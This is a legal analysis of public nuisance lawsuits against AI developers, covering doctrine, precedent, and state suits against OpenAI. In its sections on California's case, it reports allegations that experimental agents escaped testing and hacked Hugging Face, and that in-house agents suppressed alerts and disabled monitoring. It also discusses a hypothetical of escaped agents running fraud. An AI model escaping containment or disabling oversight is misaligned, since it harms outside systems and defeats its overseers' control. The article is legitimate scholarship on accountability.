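# Public nuisance lawsuits against AI developers: the proposals and how well the law fits

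## What public nuisance is, and who has proposed using it against AI developers

Public nuisance is a legal claim that lets a government stop someone from interfering with rights the whole public shares, or make that person pay to repair the effects. English courts were hearing such cases by the thirteenth century, at first against people who blocked public roads. American states adopted the claim, and since the 1990s their lawyers have used it against the makers of cigarettes, lead paint, guns, opioid painkillers and e-cigarettes.

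In 2026 state attorneys general extended public nuisance claims to artificial intelligence. In June the Florida Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in part to "abate what has become a dangerous public nuisance." To abate a nuisance is to end it, or to repair its effects, under a court order. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) also seeks abatement, listing it first among its requests. Both cases depend on how far courts will extend a claim that developed from disputes over roads and rivers.

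### The definition

American courts often begin from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 821B, from 1979, defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public." Under that section, an interference may be unreasonable if the conduct significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, or if a statute or regulation already forbids it. It may also be unreasonable if the conduct is continuing or has long-lasting effects, and the person responsible knows, or has reason to know, that it significantly affects the public right.

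A blocked road shows how public nuisance differs from private nuisance, negligence and product liability. If a quarry company dumps gravel across the only road into a town and leaves it there, the gravel is a public nuisance because it interferes with a right everyone shares. The county can ask a judge to make the company clear it even if nobody has been harmed. If dust from the heap makes the yard next door unusable, the householder has a claim in *private* nuisance, which protects a person's use and enjoyment of their own land. A cyclist who rides into the heap at night and is injured can sue the company for negligence, because it failed to take the reasonable care it owed road users. If the gravel fell because the truck's tailgate had a badly designed latch, the cyclist can also sue the truck's manufacturer under product liability law. Negligence and product liability claims start from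 a particular person's injury and usually end in compensation, while public nuisance starts from a condition that affects everybody, and its traditional remedy is an order to end it.

This difference is a large part of why the claim attracts people suing over a product. According to the defense lawyers Worden, Foley and colleagues (2024), in *The Historical Development of Public Nuisance*, states that pleaded nuisance against tobacco companies did not have to prove that cigarettes were defective or that smoking had caused any particular person's cancer, and the companies could not argue that smokers were partly to blame. The lawyers regard pleading nuisance in these cases as a way around the ordinary rules.

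The definition was originally narrower. William Prosser, who first drafted the section, called a public nuisance a "criminal interference" with a public right, because every successful action he found involved conduct that was also a crime. Members of the Institute who wanted room for environmental lawsuits objected. Prosser resigned, and his successor replaced "criminal" with "unreasonable." Merrill (2023), in *The New Public Nuisance*, calls the result a "Rorschach blot" that gives a business no way to predict what the law forbids. The definition leaves open, for example, whether a convenience store commits a public nuisance by selling sugary drinks to overweight children, or whether a phone maker does because drivers look at their phones. The Institute concedes part of the point in its own commentary, writing that a court "is acting without an established and recognized standard" when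 a case falls outside the traditional categories and no legislature has acted.

The main scholarly defense of these suits is Kendrick's *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), which treats them as a second-best response when regulation has failed. Merrill's article is a reply to Kendrick, and their central disagreement is over who should decide contested social policy. Merrill thinks courts should not do so without direction from a legislature, while Kendrick thinks the failures of legislatures and agencies are the reason to let courts act.

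AI development is not a traditional category of nuisance, so the wording of each state's statute matters a lot. California's covers anything "injurious to health" and treats a nuisance as public when it affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. That wording gives a judge more basis for treating AI development as a nuisance than a statute that only lists specific nuisances, such as gambling dens and brothels.

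### Who may sue

Governments bring most public nuisance cases because they represent the public, whose right is at stake. A private person who wants to sue must usually show a special injury, meaning harm that differs in kind, not just in degree, from what everyone else suffered. In the gravel example, the injured cyclist has a claim, but a commuter who drives an extra ten miles every day does not, since the whole town faces the same detour. *Unfriended*, Young's 2026 study of nuisance suits against social media companies, gives the example of an oil spill that closes a beach to everybody, where the people who fish there for a living also lose income. Public bodies other than prosecutors may have to show a special injury too. A school district, for instance, may count as a private plaintiff in some states.

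The rule is awkward for people worried about advanced AI, because the danger they have in mind threatens everyone alike. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, faced a version of this problem in 2025 when he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He had spent two years trying unsuccessfully to interest state legislators in an Office of AI Safety. His essay in Scientific American, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, describes the aim as a pause that would keep OpenAI out of Hawaii until it adopted safeguards it had itself endorsed, such as devoting 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. Hunt pleaded public nuisance alongside product liability and negligence, arguing that releasing ever more capable systems without adequate safety measures interfered with public rights. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and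 abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

The judge never reached that argument. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025) because Hunt lacked standing, the personal stake that Article III of the Constitution requires of anyone who sues in federal court. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, is linked to the defendant's conduct, and has some likelihood of being remedied by a ruling. The judge emphasized the tentative wording of Hunt's complaint, which said that jobs "could face" disruption and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture. The judge found these harms too speculative and no different for Hunt than for any other resident, and held that his expertise in AI safety did not give him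 standing. The order he wanted would also not have solved the problem, since OpenAI's competitors could have kept offering comparable systems in Hawaii.

The judge was applying Article III standing, which is separate from the special injury rule. Article III limits what federal courts can hear in any type of case, while the special injury rule is part of nuisance law and also applies to private plaintiffs in state court. Hunt had argued that Hawaii's courts are more welcoming to people with technical knowledge and a record of public involvement, and the judge answered only that the federal test is stricter. An advocate who sued in state court might therefore get further on standing but would still face the special injury rule, which does not apply to an attorney general.

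The court let Hunt amend every claim except one, which rested on a doctrine that binds only state agencies. He filed a new complaint and again asked for an injunction. On October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI repeated the arguments that had succeeded earlier, that possible future harms are not an injury and that barring the company from one state would not remedy them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

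In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. They describe incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, allegedly broke into outside computer systems, and they quote the companies' leaders on the chance of catastrophe. The title of their filing, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, names only the California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, though one would expect to find such allegations in a public nuisance suit.

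That statute has its own standing test, which suits an organization better. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, but the loss need not differ in kind from anyone else's. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an advocacy group can meet the test with resources it diverted to counter a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. The statute also lets plaintiffs use violations of other laws to show that a practice is "unlawful." Plaintiffs can win only injunctions and the return of money, not damages, but that limit matters little to groups whose aim is to make the companies stop.

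### What earlier suits over products achieved

The states that have sued OpenAI face a different problem from Hunt's. An AI model is something a company makes and sells, or at least offers to customers, and courts have disagreed for decades about whether a lawful product can be a public nuisance. A California appeals court rejected the idea early, in 1971, when it dismissed a smog claim brought on behalf of more than seven million Los Angeles residents against car makers and hundreds of other defendants. The court reasoned that making cars was legal and that regulating them was the legislature's job.

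The tobacco lawsuits made public nuisance claims look more useful, although they did not change the law. Mississippi filed the first complaint with a nuisance claim in 1994, and some forty others followed over the next three years. In 1998 the companies settled for $246 billion. By then only one court had ruled on the nuisance theory. In 1997 a federal judge in Texas rejected it, holding that the state's statute covered places used for activities such as gambling and prostitution, and declined to expand the statute. Worden and colleagues think that the nuisance claim may still have added to the pressure to settle. It is hard to say how much, because the states were also pressing other theories.

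California's lead paint case is the best precedent for a government plaintiff, because it went to trial and survived an appeal. Ten cities and counties sued paint companies over lead that was still poisoning children in old houses. In 2014 the trial judge ordered three of the companies, ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund, which pays for programs to repair a nuisance's effects rather than for past losses. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017) the Court of Appeal upheld the companies' liability, but only for houses built before 1951, because there wasn't enough evidence that they had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950. The case settled in 2019 for $305 million.

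The plaintiffs in *ConAgra* had to show that the companies promoted a particular use of a dangerous product while they actually knew of the hazard, and that this promotion helped cause the condition the court ordered them to fix. Selling the product was not enough. An AI developer's advertising and its internal documents about risk would therefore matter a great deal in a California case.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court, by contrast, held in 2021 that public nuisance does not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reversed a 2019 judgment ordering Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards addressing the state's opioid crisis, which a trial judge had issued after finding that the company's misleading marketing of painkillers was a public nuisance. The court said that harm from a product rarely violates a right that the public holds in common, and that a manufacturer has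 no control over its product after the sale. It also worried that companies could face endless liability, even for products they had sold decades earlier. On this view, people harmed by a product should sue under product liability law and prove everything it requires.

The two rulings come from different states and interpret different statutes, so neither overrides the other. Still, Goldberg (2024), in the *New York University Law Review*, finds that state high courts have mostly been closer to Oklahoma's position, but that some lower courts have been more receptive and this has helped produce settlements worth billions of dollars. A legally doubtful claim can lead to a large settlement if it survives long enough to frighten the defendant. The e-cigarette maker JUUL settled with school districts and others for more than $1.7 billion although, as Young notes, hardly any of the claims reached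 a decision on the merits.

### The proposals for AI

Scholars had connected algorithms with nuisance well before any state sued. Jack Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, introduced the idea of "algorithmic nuisance" in a 2016 lecture, published the following year. As Balkin (2016), in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, explains it, the harm that algorithms do resembles pollution more than it resembles deliberate discrimination: a company uses its computing power to push the costs of its business onto other people. He had in mind systems that score and sort people, for example by marking someone as a bad risk by mistake. The idea covers companies that have no contract with the people they affect, as a review of Balkin's later work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out. (Balkin would put companies that do deal directly with users under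 a separate duty of good faith.)

Balkin uses public nuisance mainly as an analogy, from which he derives duties of transparency, due process and accountability. He wants companies to bear the costs they now shift to others, but he does not set out a lawsuit for an attorney general to file. The harms he describes would also be difficult to sue over as a public nuisance. If a thousand people have wrong risk scores, each has been wronged individually, which is not obviously the same as losing a right they held in common.

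Since then, law reviews have published little specifically on public nuisance and AI developers, but the wider literature on AI and tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is growing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that tort law will be the main way of governing the most advanced models until legislatures regulate their development and release in advance.

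Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham who once worked for New York's attorney general, argued for more immediate action in a September 2026 interview with the AI critic Gary Marcus. *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?* (Marcus, 2026) mentions nuisance in only one sentence. Teachout calls it relevant, along with the rule that someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. She mainly wants officials to investigate under existing laws, including those on computer crime, consumer protection and defective products, by subpoenaing OpenAI's internal records and finding out who knew what before its agents broke into other organizations' systems. She also supports new legislation, but thinks that starting there excuses prosecutors and attorneys general from acting.

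Teachout does not say what a court should order in a nuisance case. Her emphasis on investigation is still relevant to such a case, because liability in *ConAgra* depended on the defendants' actual knowledge of the hazard, and a state would use subpoenas to get evidence of that knowledge.

The most ambitious version of the idea would treat the risk of human extinction itself as the nuisance, and ask a court to stop companies from building systems that might cause it. American courts are much more willing to forbid conduct that resembles something that has already killed people. The closest comparisons are probably with a contractor who builds a bridge from poor materials, or an owner who lets a dangerous animal run loose. A judge would have to accept that training a powerful AI model is similar, and the natural evidence would be the harms that chatbots and escaped agents have already caused.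 Judges have had little patience with the argument in its general form. A federal judge in California told a group of plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" when they brought AI's risks to humanity before the court in 2024.

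## Whether harm from AI meets the elements of the claim

A state that sues an AI developer for public nuisance is making an argument with four premises:

1. The harm interferes with a right that the public holds in common.
2. The developer's interference with that right is unreasonable.
3. The developer's conduct causes the interference.
4. The interference is continuing, or threatens to happen.

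A developer has to defeat only one element of the claim to win, and states disagree about what each element requires. The suits that Florida and California have filed against OpenAI have different weaknesses, because Florida's suit began with what ChatGPT did to its users, while California's is about agents that attacked outsiders during the company's own tests.

### What the states allege

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ten counts. Four allege unfair or deceptive trade practices. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The nuisance count is short and relies on the conduct described in the other nine. According to the state, that conduct has injured public health, safety and peace by encouraging self-harm,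 violence, eating disorders, addiction to ChatGPT and cognitive decline, especially among teenagers. Its examples include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly consulted the chatbot, as the ABA Journal reported in *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

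Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as deception. The states allege that OpenAI told parents and others its products were safe when they were not. A deception claim does not require a public right, so a state could win on that charge even where a nuisance claim would fail. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

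California's suit is entirely about OpenAI's testing of its models. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California began investigating after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and sued on November 16. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it was testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about.

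*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) summarizes the nuisance theory as the claim that OpenAI puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

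The only reported ruling so far in the Florida and California cases was about which court should hear Florida's, not whether ChatGPT is a nuisance. The defendants moved Florida's case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September the court sent it back to state court. Florida's consumer protection claims rest partly on violations of a federal children's privacy law, but that did not give the federal court jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

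### Is the injury public, or many private ones?

The Restatement's commentary describes a public right as collective, unlike each person's right not to be assaulted, defrauded or negligently injured. Private injuries, however many, therefore do not by themselves violate a public right. The Illinois Supreme Court applied this reasoning to guns in *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004). It was reluctant to recognize a public right to be free from the threat that some people will misuse a legal product, and gave liquor, cars and cell phones as other examples of such products.

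This is a serious problem for Florida. A teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm has suffered a terrible wrong, but the wrong is to that teenager, not the public, and the family can sue over it. Many families and users are already suing. Bernard and Hendrix count sixteen suits against OpenAI that one advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, had helped file in California's state courts by mid-October.

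Florida's best reply is that ChatGPT also endangers people who don't use it. Students at a university did not agree to share a campus with someone whom a chatbot had helped to plan a shooting. Florida's statute also covers nuisances that injure "the health of the citizens in general," which fits a claim about public health better than a rule drawn from cases about blocked roads. But Chicago lost when it made much the same argument about guns and unsafe streets. Florida would probably need to show that ChatGPT has raised the level of violence or self-harm across the state, which a handful of cases can't establish.

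California has an easier argument, since almost everyone depends on connected computers. When the state's Court of Appeal upheld liability for lead paint, it called housing an "essential community resource," like water and electricity, and the state could say the same about the internet. OpenAI can answer that Hugging Face's servers are private property and that breaking into them wronged one company. That is true, but an act that harms one party can still endanger the public. A shooting range whose bullets land on a highway endangers everyone who drives there, even if only one car has been hit. The state also alleges that later attacks reached a foreign government's health data and databases of code that many applications use. Of these, the alleged attack on shared code is most like poisoning a public well, because it could harm everyone who relies on that code.

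California's statute requires that a public nuisance affect a considerable number of people "at the same time." Eighty incidents of losing control of an AI might not meet that test if each affected a different system or affected nobody. The state would have a stronger claim if it described the nuisance as a single continuing danger from unsafe testing rather than as a collection of separate attacks.

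### When is developing AI unreasonable?

A developer will argue that its product is lawful and useful. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and OpenAI can point out that very few of them are seriously harmed. If the question were whether chatbots as a whole do more harm than good, Florida would struggle to prove its case.

The state can focus more narrowly on the choices OpenAI made in building and releasing ChatGPT. It alleges that Altman personally pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review, that the company ignored warnings from its own scientists, and that it dissolved teams working on safety. Whether a company could easily have avoided the harm matters a lot here, and a few more weeks of testing would have been only a small inconvenience to the public.

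Florida also relies on alleged violations of the children's privacy law. Breaking a statute can make an interference unreasonable, but only if the violation is related to the interference. For example, collecting a twelve-year-old's data without a parent's consent may be illegal but not increase the risk of a shooting.

OpenAI's strongest defense in California is that somebody has to test dangerous models. Developers sometimes remove safeguards because they need to know what a model can do before they release it, and a lab that never ran such tests would be less safe. California's complaint allows for such testing. Its main objection is that OpenAI ran the tests in an environment it should have known was flawed, without adequate monitoring.

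Pusateri's point about other labs helps OpenAI less than it may seem. If no lab can reliably contain its agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but the labs' shared inability is also a reason to think the activity is dangerous. American courts treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugboats had them.

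### Who caused the harm?

Under the usual test of causation, a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. That test gives odd results when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. If two careless people start fires that merge and burn down a house, each can say the other's fire would have destroyed it anyway. Courts therefore often ask whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in bringing about the harm. The contribution has to be more than trivial, but it need not be the largest. The California Supreme Court has said an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part is too little.

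Florida uses the phrase "substantial factor" in its negligence counts. For the nuisance count, the state would need evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the wider condition it wants the court to abate, but it would not need to prove what caused each suicide. Chat transcripts can help show what happened to one user, but to show that ChatGPT has caused cognitive decline among Florida's teenagers, the state would need other evidence, such as a comparison between teenagers who use it heavily and similar teenagers who do not.

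Some states also require the defendant to have controlled the thing that caused the harm at the time it caused it. The Rhode Island Supreme Court imposed this rule when it threw out that state's lead paint case in 2008. California courts instead ask whether the defendant created or helped create the nuisance.

Florida also has a precedent that could hinder a nuisance suit against an AI developer. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers for nuisance, and the trial judge held that they could not be liable for a nuisance unless they controlled the activity that caused it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), calling the suit an attempt to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary." Florida trial judges ordinarily must follow such a decision unless another of the state's appeals courts has disagreed.

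The state can distinguish ChatGPT from a gun because a gun maker loses control of the gun when it sells it, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls and can change the chatbot's behavior overnight. But Florida has complicated this argument by alleging in its product liability count that ChatGPT is defective "when it leaves Defendants' control," which OpenAI's lawyers could quote back. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, but they eventually have to choose which one to prove.

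Causation is harder to prove when the harm results from a crime, because a person who freely decides to commit a crime can break the legal link between an earlier actor and the harm. Courts call that person an intervening or superseding cause. This exception does not apply when the crime is the risk that made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries cannot escape liability for the next one just because the burglar chose to commit it.

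OpenAI has already raised this defense against private plaintiffs. It asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If ChatGPT supplied only facts that anyone could find in a library, its contribution looks small. But Florida alleges that ChatGPT "proactively aids, abets, and promotes dangerous activities," as quoted by News From The States. The answer may depend on whether the transcripts show that the chatbot encouraged the plan or only answered questions.

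#### A wave of voice-cloning fraud

Suppose 5,000 criminals use AI to imitate people's voices. They call 40,000 parents and grandparents in one state, pretend to be relatives who need bail money, and steal $200 million. One company's online service generates the voices for 60 percent of the calls. Four other online services account for 9 percent each, and a model that anyone can download and run privately accounts for the remaining 4 percent.

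The state's first difficulty is that the Restatement lists being defrauded as an example of a private injury. The state would have to argue that the fraud has damaged something shared, perhaps because families no longer trust genuine calls from hospitals or the police. Suppose it succeeds, and can also show that the largest company kept letting strangers clone voices without checking for consent after the police had warned it about the calls.

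The company can still say that the criminals would have switched to another service if it had turned them away. This argument is strong under the usual test of causation but weaker under the substantial factor test, because 60 percent of the calls is not trivial. The police warnings also make it hard to call the criminals unforeseeable. The company had a good deal of control, since it could have closed their accounts at any time.

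The developer of the downloadable model cannot recall copies from private computers, and it may have no records that would let anyone confirm its 4 percent share. It would probably win in a state that requires control. In California it could rely on the lead paint ruling, because it promoted its model for audiobooks, not for fraud.

The state has a plausible case against one company but weak cases against the other five, even though those five together contributed to the theft of about $80 million, assuming losses were proportional to the number of calls.

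If the calls instead came from a single developer's own agents, which had escaped during a test and begun raising money by fraud, there would be no criminals to break the chain of causation, no customers, and no need to divide responsibility among six companies. The calls would not have happened without the test. The developer would have chosen the task, run the computers and been able to shut them down, and its logs might record which calls its agents made.

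The developer would still have a poor defense if it argued that the agents did something it never intended, because the law does not treat an AI agent as a person whose free choice relieves someone else of responsibility. An unintended escape is more like a reservoir bursting than a stranger committing a crime. The developer would also struggle to claim surprise after earlier escapes. California says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable," and that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

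The Oklahoma Supreme Court's objection about control after a sale also doesn't apply to testing, because OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone. Causation is therefore the strongest part of California's case, though it is one of the weakest parts of Florida's.

### Is the danger still there?

OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack ended in July and that a past event is not a nuisance.

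California replies that the attack was a symptom of practices that have continued. It cites later attacks, the more than 80 losses of control, and OpenAI's October disclosure, reported by Boone, that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other states had already taken a similar view. In an August letter to Altman, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote of an "imminent risk" from OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe. They demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

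In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of the episode, reports that training has resumed without live internet access. If that containment works, the danger California describes is smaller than it was in July. The change would not automatically defeat the claim, because courts can still issue an order when a defendant has stopped voluntarily but remains free to start again. A judge would most want evidence of how many agents have escaped since the changes.

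Florida has taken an approach similar to California's. On September 28 it asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. The state argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and reports of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

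The motion does not fit the June complaint well. In that complaint, Florida described the nuisance as harm to ChatGPT's users and the people around them. A temporary order is supposed to protect the plaintiff while the court decides the claims it has made. Keeping minors off ChatGPT follows from Florida's claims. Halting the development of new models because agents broke into other companies' computers is harder to connect to them, and Florida may need to amend its complaint.

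### A catastrophe that has not happened

If an AI system threatened to kill everyone, the right at stake would clearly be public, but the harm is still a prediction. Courts can forbid an *anticipatory nuisance*, one that has not yet occurred, but they require strong evidence. The plaintiff generally has to show that the activity would be a nuisance if the predicted harm came about, that the harm is highly probable or nearly certain, and that compensation afterwards would be inadequate. In *New York v. New Jersey* (1921), a dispute over sewage in New York Bay, the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing evidence" of a serious threatened injury and refused to stop the project.

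Judges have practical reasons to be cautious about stopping an activity before it causes harm. Predictions of disaster are often wrong, and an order based on a wrong prediction stops lawful work needlessly. If the judge refuses the order and the harm then begins, the plaintiff can usually return to court. This last reason does not apply to extinction, which is why advocates think the ordinary test is too strict for AI.

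Public nuisance claims over future harm have some support in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with state permits. Expert witnesses testified that the ground could sink and let chemicals escape, or that the chemicals might react and explode. The Illinois Supreme Court found future harm highly probable and upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test too demanding, and would have required a lower probability when the possible harm was more severe.

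A 10 percent chance of human extinction would easily justify an order under Ryan's approach, but not under the majority's test, which requires the harm to be highly probable. California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term," but a meaningful risk could be well below 50 percent. Florida cites Altman's belief that AI could cause human extinction, though as evidence that ChatGPT's design is defective.

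Under Ryan's approach, almost any probability is enough if the harm is large enough, so a judge could end up forbidding research on the basis of a one-in-a-million guess. The experts in *Wilsonville* could point to particular chemicals, a particular mine and a way for one to leak into the other. Estimates of extinction from AI depend much more on judgment, and informed people disagree about them enormously. Competitors could also carry on if a court stopped one developer, a problem that counted against Hunt in Hawaii. The full headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* includes the answer "Not So Fast," which reflects lawyers' doubts about such suits.

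Older cases may be more useful to a state. Courts treated gunpowder stored in the middle of a town as a public nuisance even before it exploded, because it already endangered the neighbors. A state could argue that testing poorly contained AI agents is a nuisance for the same reason. It would then have to prove that the testing is dangerous now, but not that AI will one day destroy humanity.

The state would also need to prove a much more modest prediction, that agents will escape again and damage systems people rely on, such as a hospital's or a bank's. If OpenAI really has lost control of its agents more than 80 times, another escape is quite likely unless its new containment is much better. The state would still have to show that the next escape is likely to do serious harm, since most incidents apparently have not. A court can assess that by examining security logs and test results with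 the help of experts.

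## What a court could order, compared with strict liability and punitive damages

If a state proves every element of public nuisance, the judge then decides what the developer must do about it. The standard remedy is an abatement order, which might require the quarry company that blocked the road to clear the gravel itself or pay into a fund for the county to clear it.

The county could spend that fund only on fixing the road, whereas the injured cyclist could spend damages on anything. In *ConAgra*, the California Court of Appeal said that a government suing on the public's behalf cannot recover money it has already spent on repairs. So after an attack by escaped AI agents, a state could not use the fund to recover what it had already paid to rebuild its servers, but it might get money to search public systems for hidden access that the agents left behind.

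### New Mexico v. Meta

The closest decided case is about social media. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023, and the court split the case into two trials. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by misleading young users about the risks of its platforms. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total.

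Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May and ruled for the state in August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can make a factory stop its emissions but should not close it down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and decided that the pollution was psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation. He found that a public right was at stake because the harm spread beyond Meta's users and burdened schools, hospitals and the police.

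The state's evidence on causation included an analysis of a survey of New Mexico school students. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid preferred the state's witnesses and found that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a youth mental health crisis.

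But Ward's estimate covers all social media, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube or TikTok daily than Instagram. To connect the harm to Meta in particular, the judge relied partly on school staff who said Instagram caused most of their problems. That is weaker evidence than the survey, but he only had to find that Meta's contribution was substantial. Florida would need a similar analysis for ChatGPT, which has existed for a much shorter time.

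#### The fund

New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion, according to Salvatore (2026), in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, on top of the jury's penalty:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
| Referral and coordination of care | $15 million |
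| Running and evaluating the program | $9 million |

He cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years because a longer plan would have funded treatment for harms that do not exist yet. He also excluded funding for new clinics and reduced the total because other social media companies share responsibility. A developer whose own agents escaped from a test could not expect that last reduction.

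Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case with an abatement fund, so he relied on rulings from elsewhere, including *ConAgra*. Paying for teenagers' therapy is close to compensating them for an injury, which gives Meta an obvious argument on appeal.

#### What the judge ordered and refused

Most of the conduct orders protect users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must turn off most push notifications overnight and during school hours, hide "like" counts unless a parent allows them, and limit use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month. It must not recommend a child's account to an adult stranger or let the stranger message the child.

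Judge Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent minors from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its AI chatbots, and to prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor. Meta had expressed surprise that people were not using the chatbots as intended. Biedscheid pointed out that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, and he held that misuse of the chatbots was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected." Plaintiffs are likely to quote that passage against AI developers who blame their users for misuse.

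He refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, although he agreed that they contribute to addictive use. He thought such orders might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought that restricting only Meta could do it unreasonable damage, because its competitors use the same features and were not part of the case. He declined to appoint a child safety monitor because the state's proposal was too vague about what the monitor would check.

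Meta said it would appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" and planned to seek payment in the meantime, as Lohmann (2026) reported in *New Mexico Attorney General lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*. The five years of conduct orders stop running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. For now this is one trial judge's decision, and courts in other states do not have to follow it.

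### What a judge could order an AI developer to do

Biedscheid's use of the factory comparison suggests that a judge would be more willing to make an AI developer contain its agents than to stop it from building them. An order to "test models safely" would be too vague to enforce, but a judge could forbid the developer to run models without safeguards on any internet-connected computer. The judge could also require an outside firm to try to break out of the test environment before the developer puts each new model in it, and require the developer to report every escape to the attorney general within a day.

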